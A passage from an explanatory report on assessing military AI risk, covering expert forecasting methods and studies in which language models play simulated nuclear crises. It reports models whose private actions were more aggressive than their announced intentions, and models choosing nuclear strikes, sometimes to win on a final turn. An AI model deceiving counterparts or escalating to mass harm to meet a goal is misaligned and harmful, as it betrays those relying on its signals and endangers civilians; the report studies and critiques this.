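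Judgements of likelihood also influence a list that doesn't state them, because nobody can cut a long list of risks to ten without some idea of which are far-fetched. The team worked from the prominent themes in the interviews and literature, so prominence partly took the place of probability. AGI was included as a highly prominent, if contentious, topic, even though the team complains in the same study that talk of existential threats distracts people from humbler uses of AI such as logistics. Rough verbal ratings, like the "likely" and "somewhat likely" in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, would have let readers see and dispute the team's hunches.

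Black and colleagues called their findings a basis for further research and urged the British government to carry out a fuller assessment and keep it up to date. The government, which published the study in October 2024, said follow-on work would explore the issues in more detail and inform its international strategy. No public revision of the ten issues seems to have appeared by late 2026, although officials may have revised them privately. Black's 2026 book chapter comes closest to a sequel, returning to several of the same themes, including lethality, non-state groups and a race for AGI.

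### Interviews, workshops, surveys and Delphi rounds

The RAND Europe team relied mostly on interviews, which suit a subject where nobody yet knows which questions to ask. An expert can say that a question is badly framed, and the interviewer can follow up on an unexpected answer. But the interviewer decides afterwards how to group the remarks into themes, and another team with the same notes might find different ones.

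In a workshop, experts can correct each other immediately. If the engineer says that the launcher-finding program will soon work in snow, the attaché can ask who would maintain it in the field. But people often defer to whoever is most senior or most fluent, and an opinion voiced early can influence the rest of the discussion.

A survey asks many people the same questions so that the organisers can count the answers, but the result depends heavily on who replies. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, whom the website AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Military officers would probably have given quite different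 answers.

The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed during the Cold War, is meant to let experts exchange views as they would in a workshop, but without deferring to one another. Participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers, and then answer again, usually for several rounds. The result can depend on whether the organisers circulate the reasons for the answers too. For example, six of seven experts might put the chance that the neighbour's program works at 5 to 20 percent, while the seventh, who has seen a demonstration, says 60. The six may raise their estimates if they see the seventh's reasons. If the organisers circulate only the numbers, the seventh will probably move down, which brings the group closer to agreement but makes its overall estimate worse.

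None of these methods removes the problem of shared sources. Experts on military AI read the same reports and meet at the same conferences, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians can estimate how many fully independent experts a group is worth. If n people are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the number is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 54 people and a correlation of 0.3, which is a guess, this gives

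54 ÷ (1 + 53 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2

so the 54 would be worth about three independent experts. Raising the number of interviews to 500 would bring the figure only to 3.3. The ministry would do better to find a few people who learned about the neighbour in different ways, such as a spare-parts dealer and a defector.

Fashion is also a kind of shared source for experts' judgements. Black and colleagues conducted their interviews while ChatGPT dominated public discussion of AI. They designed their framework not to depend on language models, but they could not do much about what was on their interviewees' minds.

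### What diplomats said they would accept

Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* describes a closed workshop that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held in late May 2024 for national delegates from every UN regional group. The workshop was the second phase of the project that had produced Puscas's risk survey. The delegates scored a list of suggested measures twice, first for how politically acceptable they were and then for how much good they would do, on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (high).

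| Suggested measure | Acceptability | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for the highest-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Set up a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

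The most acceptable measure was one that each state could carry out alone. Puscas suggests that states would give up little politically by adopting it. The measure with the highest impact score would have required a commitment from states, if only a political one, and delegates found it somewhat harder to accept. Military talks did well on both impact and acceptability, perhaps because states only have to promise to attend.

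Puscas warns that the scores only illustrate the views of the states that took part, and that a larger group might have answered differently. The scores may still be better evidence on their narrow question than the views of 54 experts are on a broad one, because delegates know roughly what their governments would sign. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about how likely AI is to cause a nuclear crisis, which the workshop did not ask about.

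The two exercises also shared an adviser. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who ran UNIDIR's security and technology programme, guided and reviewed Puscas's work, gave an interview to the RAND Europe team, and served on the GC REAIM commission.

### How military forecasts from the 1990s turned out

The best test of expert judgement is whether it later proves right. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked 81 forecasts made in the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. Both men held senior posts at the US Army's research laboratory. The forecasts came from five sources: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, a US Army project, and a war novel by an Army intelligence officer.

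Ten senior Army scientists then judged the forecasts in their own fields, making 637 assessments. A forecast scored 1 if it had come entirely true and 0 if it had not come true, with partial credit in between. For a forecast to count as true, its technology had to exist in some developed country as a tested system, as a product for sale, or in operational use, even experimentally.

The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information did better than forecasts about physical things:

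| Type of technology | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

The first three groups averaged 0.87 and the other four 0.65. Another study that Kott and Perconti cite found a similar gap in civilian forecasts that experts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. According to that study, this may be because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. These results are mildly encouraging for people who forecast military AI, which is mostly a technology for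 handling information.

The scoring was generous, however. One experimental system anywhere in the developed world was enough for a forecast to count as correct, and some of the forecasts were not very daring, such as the one that a drone would carry a laser for marking targets. Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to assess, so these did not lower the forecasters' score.

Forecasts were much less accurate under a stricter rule used in another study they cite. It counted a forecast as correct only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would be correct only if the technology arrived between 2014 and 2026. Only 14 percent of long-range forecasts passed this test. Experts may therefore be fairly good at predicting what will arrive but much worse at predicting when,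 which is a problem for a ministry that has to know whether to hide its launchers this year or in ten years.

In 1981 a Delphi panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care over the next 30 years and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time, so the panel probably had some forecasting skill, but 18 predictions are too few to measure how much.

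Kott and Perconti acknowledge a more serious gap, which is that they did not count technologies nobody had predicted. A list that names ten new technologies, eight of which appear, scores 0.8. But if another 20 important technologies appear that were not on the list, it included only 8 of the 28 that appeared, or 29 percent. A laboratory deciding what to invest in cares mostly about the first figure, while a government worried about strategic surprise cares much more about the second, which nobody has calculated for these forecasts.

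### Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of predicting events. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants worked through four stages over four months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

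By September 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts 24.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

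The same advances in language models lie behind all four questions, so the forecasters' errors are closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected machines to be capturing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple program that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat a program that extended the current trend. A ministry that asks ten experts for a forecast should use the median instead of relying on the most impressive expert, and should also extend the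 current trend for comparison.

The tournament also did little to help the ministry decide whose forecasts of catastrophe to believe. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about long-term risks as those who did badly. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned that tournaments are poorly suited to such extreme risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

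The AI Digest respondents, who were much more bullish about AI than the tournament's participants, did better over a single year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
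| Score on SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents were mostly close on test scores and much less accurate on what customers and voters would do. Their one bad miss on test scores, on Cybench, may have come from misjudging how AI companies would behave as well as what the models could do. Some respondents thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny, and Epoch AI suggests that this led them to forecast too low a result.

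### Whether a technology will exist and how a rival will use it

Most of the forecasts that anyone has checked are about whether a technology will exist or how well it will perform, but the ministry wants to know what its neighbour will do with one. Kott and Perconti deliberately separated these questions, writing that technology and politico-military dynamics "deserve to be forecasted separately". They did not require a technology to have proved itself in combat, because that depends on whether a war breaks out. They also excluded nuclear weapons and discussions of strategy from their sample. Their figure of 0.76 therefore doesn't show how well experts predict escalation.

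Three of their five sources predicted swarms of armed drones that could destroy many ground targets. A defence ministry that believed this in the 1990s could have started work on ways to shoot drones down. It would still not have known which neighbours would buy the drones, or whether any neighbour would send a swarm across a border during a crisis.

For the launcher-finding program, the ministry's worst fear requires several things to happen in turn. Suppose experts think there is a 90 percent chance that such a program will work by 2035. If it works, there is a 50 percent chance that the neighbour buys it. If the neighbour buys it, there is a 30 percent chance that it goes to the missile force, and then a 10 percent chance that the missile force uses it to launch a strike in a crisis. The chance of the whole sequence is

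0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0135

or about 1.4 percent. If the engineers become certain that the program will work, the figure rises only to 1.5 percent. If the last estimate should have been 30 percent instead of 10, the figure rises to about 4 percent. The ministry's experts know most about the first number, but the answer depends far more on the last.

In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute said that AI capabilities build up faster than they are put to use, like a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Black and colleagues make a similar point about armed forces, where old procurement systems, scattered data and a shortage of skilled staff can delay adoption. But use doesn't always lag behind expectations, as the AI companies' revenue showed. Even the use of an old technology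 can surprise analysts. The Pentagon badly underestimated how fast China would add nuclear warheads, although China had known how to build them for decades.

Forecasting use is also harder because the rival can respond to the forecast, whereas publishing a prediction about radar doesn't change the physics. If the ministry announces that it expects the neighbour to hunt for its launchers, and scatters them more widely, the neighbour may abandon the program or expand it. An expert who correctly predicted the neighbour's original plan would then look wrong.

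The ministry should therefore ask different people the two questions. Engineers can estimate whether the program will recognise a launcher under snow. People who have served with the neighbour's officers, negotiated with them or sold them equipment are better placed to guess whether those officers would trust it. Getting each group's answers in writing before they meet helps keep the engineers' confidence about the software from influencing predictions of what the officers will do.

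The ministry can also test its experts on smaller questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether the missile force will renew its software contract by next December or use the program in its spring exercise. After 20 or 30 such questions, the ministry would have some record of which experts understand the neighbour's habits. It would know much less about which of them can predict what the neighbour's leaders would do in a nuclear crisis, because a spring exercise puts those leaders under very little pressure.

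## What wargames and simulated crises show

Analysts use wargames to study how a rival's leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis, because they cannot stage a real one. Players take the roles of leaders or commanders, read about a crisis and decide what to do. The organisers or a computer work out what happens next. Since 2024, researchers have also published games in which language models make every decision.

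### People facing a rival's AI

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an early study that RAND published in 2020, Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues ran a wargame in which the forces included AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much their systems did without a human, and they changed that level during the conflict to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation. Wong's team also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to reduce tension.

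The game is useful because it suggests a pathway that an analyst might otherwise miss. A commander who gives machines more control to look determined may also remove the pause in which someone could notice a mistake. But the game can't show how likely that is. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one escalation in one game is consistent with a true rate from 2.5 to 100 percent. Even a thousand repeats would measure only how often those players escalated under those rules.

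A later game comes closer to the ministry's problem of knowing that its neighbour has AI but not how the neighbour uses it. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two exercises held in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green State in a crisis with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival that was threatening Green's ally. The organisers randomly split them into two groups, one with a briefing that described Purple's AI capabilities and the other with a briefing that left them unknown. Neither group knew that Purple's moves were scripted to escalate whatever the players did.

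In the first round, both groups mixed diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and neither was significantly more forceful. Their estimates of the nuclear risk in later rounds didn't differ significantly either. The groups diverged only in the third round, after Purple had struck airfields, ports, satellites and early-warning radars. Players who knew about Purple's AI answered with limited strikes, while those who didn't chose a significantly stronger conventional response, partly to make up for what they couldn't find out.

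The experiment can't show whether AI is inherently escalatory, because Purple had AI in both groups and nobody faced a rival without it. CSIS nevertheless treats the early rounds as evidence that it isn't. There were also too few players to detect anything except a very large effect. Suppose 30 percent of people in one group and 60 percent in the other would order a strike. With about 15 players in each group, a standard test would miss that difference more than half the time. The third-round result is more interesting, although it was one of several comparisons and could be due to chance. If it holds up, ignorance of a rival's AI belongs on the ministry's list of risks.

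Games can also help experts work out recommendations. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a tabletop game that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refuses to join or cheats. That may be good advice, but the game didn't test whether the rules would prevent a collision.

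### Eight nations and fourteen days

Games with people are slow and expensive, and officials rarely have time to play twice, whereas language models can play hundreds of games. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, designed the version that later researchers have copied and criticised most. A single model played all eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation had a colour for a name, a short history and a set of goals. Each day it could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ran from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. A second model then described the consequences. In the prompts, the researchers told the players that their actions would have real effects and didn't mention a simulation.

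The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes models more helpful and less harmful. All five showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even when the game began in peace. The nations tended to arm against each other. Escalation was often sudden, and in rare cases it ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

To compare games, Rivera and colleagues gave every action an escalation score. The scores ran from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. A nation that opened peace talks 30 times and launched one nuclear strike would therefore score

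30 × (−2) + 60 = 0

The weights reflect the researchers' judgement of how serious each act is, and one rare event can change an average a great deal.

A year later, Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, partly repeated the experiment to see how easily a user could lower the scores. They used only the peaceful starting scenario and a small open model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to escalate readily because it had little safety training. They either changed its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, or added a short passage to its roughly 1,800-word instructions. They ran each version ten times.

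| Version | Average score per nation | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| With a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Told to balance its goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told to think about de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |

In the original version, the nations took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions each per game, or about six in total across eight nations and ten games. When prompted for de-escalation strategies, they took no nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

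The result is encouraging for a ministry that wants to use such a model itself, although every version still escalated somewhat over the 14 days and the study didn't measure whether calmer nations achieved their goals. The result is less reassuring about a neighbour's model. If fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve the escalation score, 50 different words could presumably raise it, and the ministry would never see the neighbour's prompt.

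### Payne's tournament

The best-known games set newer models against each other. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Over 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

The models led two fictional nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 warheads, and Beta had 347 but a much larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The models chose from a 30-option escalation ladder adapted from one that the strategist Herman Kahn published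 in 1965. They saw each option's description but not its number.

| Value | Options |
| --- | --- |
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from a formal protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals, from saying that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" to targeting the rival's forces |
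| 450 | A tactical (battlefield) nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | A nuclear attack on a homeland base; several tactical strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities; a final warning |
| 1000 | A nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices. When models backed down, they did so only by using less force.

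The models' announcements were also often misleading. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of the escalation ladder. In the middle of the ladder, where nuclear signalling begins, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements half the time overall, and its opponents rated it the least credible of the three.

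### Deadlines and accidents

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Whoever held more territory at the deadline would win. In eleven of those twelve games, though, one side gained enough territory to win outright, often well before the deadline. The deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than the other models'.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Sides that reached 450 or higher |
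| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 12 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 9 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 11 of 14 |

GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher on one of the six sides it played without a deadline and on all eight it played with one. In one game, two countries competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, then launched a tactical strike and won.

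This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If deadlines had no effect, nine crossings scattered at random over 14 sides would include all eight deadline sides only about 0.3 percent of the time. A more serious problem is that the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that "all options must be considered" because the alternative was the destruction of the regime. Payne acknowledges that the effects of deadline and story can't be fully separated.

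The final turn of a game is also unlike the last day of a real ultimatum. The game ends after turn 15, so nobody can retaliate, no ally can walk away and no population has to live with fallout. A losing player therefore gives up nothing by striking on that turn. A real leader would have to face those consequences, which is a large part of why nuclear threats deter anyone.

Payne added random accidents as well. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, there was a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance that the game would push it one to three steps up the ladder. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. If both sides act at nuclear levels for ten turns, with a 10 percent chance each time, the chance of at least one accident is

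1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88 percent. In the tournament, 86 percent of games had one.

In two of the three cases where a model reached full strategic nuclear war, it did so by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and, in the other, several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but the game turned both choices into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose strategic war, and Claude never reached it. In some games, models treated their own accidents as an opportunity. After one accident, Gemini planned to use its new reputation for recklessness to keep the territory it had gained.

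The rule is useful for studying how players react to accidents, but not for estimating how common accidents are, because Payne set the rate. Accidents in the game also always cause escalation, while a real malfunction might just as easily stop a missile from launching.

### What the 95 percent figure counts

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to threats in its headline but also quotes Payne as saying that 95 percent of games included tactical nuclear use.

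Payne's paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games. In the same 20 games, at least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne counts as tactical use. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, a game that ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond a first nuclear signal. The paper also describes tactical use as less common than signalling, because there it counts sides instead of games. Of the 42 sides, 41 made nuclear signals and 32 reached 450 or higher.

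Axios is right that the figure covers nuclear use, but a game could also count as tactical use if a side only threatened cities, because the threats at 850 and 950 are also above 450. Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If no strike followed in any of those games, a real strike occurred in 17 of 21 games, or 81 percent. The true number is therefore between 17 and 20, which is still very high.

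A second figure has been confused in the same way. Axios and Payne's own King's College London essay, *Shall we play a game*, both report that opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after a nuclear attack. In the paper, the 25 percent covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere signals. After actions at 450 or higher, the figure is 18 percent in one passage and 14 percent (4 of 28) in another.

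### Threats are common and strikes are rare when models answer once

In August 2026, two studies asked models for a single decision instead of having them play a long game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. About half concerned crises, and the model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The team varied the country the model was advising, added alarming sentences to some prompts, and asked every question five times, which produced 380,560 answers.

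Each of the eight models chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers on crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 percent of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The gap between 2 percent here and 95 percent in Payne's tournament is smaller than it looks, because one figure counts answers and the other counts games. An average game in the tournament contained about 31 decisions. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2 percent of its decisions, and each decision were independent, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

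1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

or 47 percent. A figure of 95 percent would take a rate of about 9 percent per decision. The tournament's models were still a good deal more willing to use nuclear weapons, but by a factor of roughly five instead of fifty.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this most, and 78 percent of its nuclear answers came from questions to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. Two officers who asked it the same question might get conflicting advice, with one warned against escalation and the other told to make a nuclear threat.

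The country being advised affected the answers more than added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Across all models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States, while the added sentences raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect real doctrine. In a sample that the team read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But if a ministry tells a model to play a neighbouring country, the answers will probably reflect that country's reputation in the model's training text, much of which outsiders may have written.

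An earlier benchmark by a team that Jensen also led had different results. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, models in that study were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The benchmark covered different models and many questions that weren't about nuclear weapons, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim about which countries AI will treat as aggressive.

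### One decision in four languages

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, changed only the language of the prompt. A model advised Alpha, a nation competing with Beta for a resource called oranium. The first nine rounds were scripted. In the tenth and last, the model chose a pressure level from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a nuclear launch. Beta had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics.

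The table shows how often six of the nine models launched when Alpha was already winning easily and did not need to. Each figure is a percentage of 30 runs.

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 97 | 100 | 97 |
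| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 97 |

Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro were more restrained in Japanese than in English. But Gemini Pro launched every time in French and Portuguese, so English was not always the language with the most launches. Models that nearly always launched in English did so in every language.

In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet, Touchent told the model which language to reason in. Given an English prompt, it launched in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. Translation errors in the prompt can't explain that drop, because the prompt was in English both times. But the launch rate with English reasoning had been only 40 percent before Touchent added the instruction to analyse everything in English, so adding that apparently harmless sentence had about as large an effect as changing the language.

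Touchent suggests that Japanese texts connect nuclear weapons with victims more than English ones do. Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its English reasoning included words such as "civilians" or "ethical", and in 11 of the 17 runs where it did not. This is only an association, and Touchent chose the words after reading the answers.

The ministry should be careful about testing models only in its own language. Jensen and colleagues used English throughout, and Touchent didn't test Chinese, Russian or Korean, so these studies don't show how the models would advise officers who work in those languages.

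### Whether the game causes the escalation

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its results differ enormously.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
| --- | --- |
| Jensen and colleagues: one multiple-choice answer | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne: long game without a deadline | 1 of 6 sides (450 or higher) |
| Payne: game with a deadline | 8 of 8 sides (450 or higher) |
| Touchent: last round, no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs |

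Answers that vary this much do not suggest one fixed attitude to nuclear weapons. The results follow the rules of each game quite closely. In Touchent's game, launching guarantees victory without penalty. In Payne's, the side that chooses the higher rung on the escalation ladder gains territory in proportion to the gap, so a player that concedes while its rival attacks can expect to lose ground. Threats against cities also have limited effect on territory until one side has used a nuclear weapon. The models couldn't see the numbers, but they could see what had happened on earlier turns.

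League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, came across the same problem by accident in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. They had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute and let the players set their own goals and write their own moves. The two sides avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the stated goal or the freedom to invent moves explains why their results differ from Payne's.

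Others blame the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They keep their doubts private, so a model trained on public text learns mainly the exaggeration.

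Training text and the rules of each game could both explain part of the results. The same model can be calm in one game and launch in another, which training text can't easily explain. But Claude Opus never launched in a position where GPT-5.2 did so every time in English, so the rules can't be the only cause. Framing the tests as games probably also makes escalation more likely. Touchent used a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. The results therefore leave out these refusals, which are one of the safeguards an officer might encounter.

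### What carries over to a real rival

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of such decisions. The neighbour is more likely to use a model to summarise reports or draft options. Whether its officers would follow a bad suggestion depends on how people respond to machine advice, which analysts cannot learn from any of the games between models.

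There is also little evidence comparing the models with people. Payne's tournament had no human players, and neither did the benchmark. In 2024, Max Lamparth and five colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Touchent quotes them as concluding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario. Payne puts it more strongly, saying that the models were significantly more aggressive. According to Jensen and colleagues, the game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether people would use nuclear weapons less often than models do.

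Real leaders also have staffs, allies and intelligence agencies. In the tournament, one model made every decision for a country and could not ask for a second opinion or telephone the other capital. The people in the CSIS game asked for these things, and tried to slow the crisis down and speak to Purple directly. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery in which heavily computerised wargames were more likely to reach nuclear use, perhaps because players felt the weight of their decisions less. Human games also distort behaviour because, as League and Dawson point out, players want to do something, while real governments often wait.

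The neighbour may also use different models from those tested. Payne tested only American models. The two August studies included DeepSeek and Qwen, which appear in Chinese military tenders, but in the benchmark Chinese models were both the most and the least inclined to choose nuclear options, so knowing that a model is Chinese wouldn't help the ministry much. An army would probably add its own documents and instructions, and Jensen and colleagues think any such system needs separate testing. The program that looks for missile launchers isn't a language model giving advice.

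Results also date quickly. The newest models in these studies include Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers had released stronger models by late 2026, but no comparable nuclear crisis tests of the newer models seem to have appeared. Some researchers also worked on more than one study. Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider worked on both Rivera's games and the comparison with experts, and Jensen and Yasir Atalan worked on both the CSIS game and the benchmark. Several of the benchmark's other creators work for Scale AI, which Rivera and colleagues describe as building military decision systems for the US government.

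Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models reveal something about the models but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. League and Dawson accept this but think it makes the games more important, because people and AI will probably make future decisions together. A state that knows which model its rival consults could try to predict that model's advice.

The best-supported finding so far is that language models give inconsistent advice. Their advice varied when researchers changed the temperature setting, the deadline, the country, the language or the stated goal, and sometimes when they repeated the same question. This justifies including on the ministry's list the risk that a language model in the neighbour's command post could give contradictory advice about the same event, but not the claim that AI will use nuclear weapons in 95 percent of crises.

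The ministry could examine that entry with games of its own. It might give a model the role of adviser to the neighbour's missile commander, tell it that 12 launchers have left their garages, and change one detail at a time, such as the stated reliability of the report or the commander's orders. To tell reliably whether a change doubles how often the model advises a strike, from 10 to 20 percent, the ministry would need about 200 runs of each version, which would take a computer a few hours. But every run would share the model's biases, so the ministry would also have to give the same report to some experienced officers and compare their answers with the model's.

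## How people rely on machines: experiments, accidents and recent wars

Most military AI produces output that a person then has to act on. If the neighbour's program reports that the ministry's missile launchers have left their garages, the danger depends partly on whether the officer on duty believes it. Officers can trust a program's advice too much (automation bias) or reject advice they have good reason to trust (algorithm aversion).

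### An experiment in nine countries

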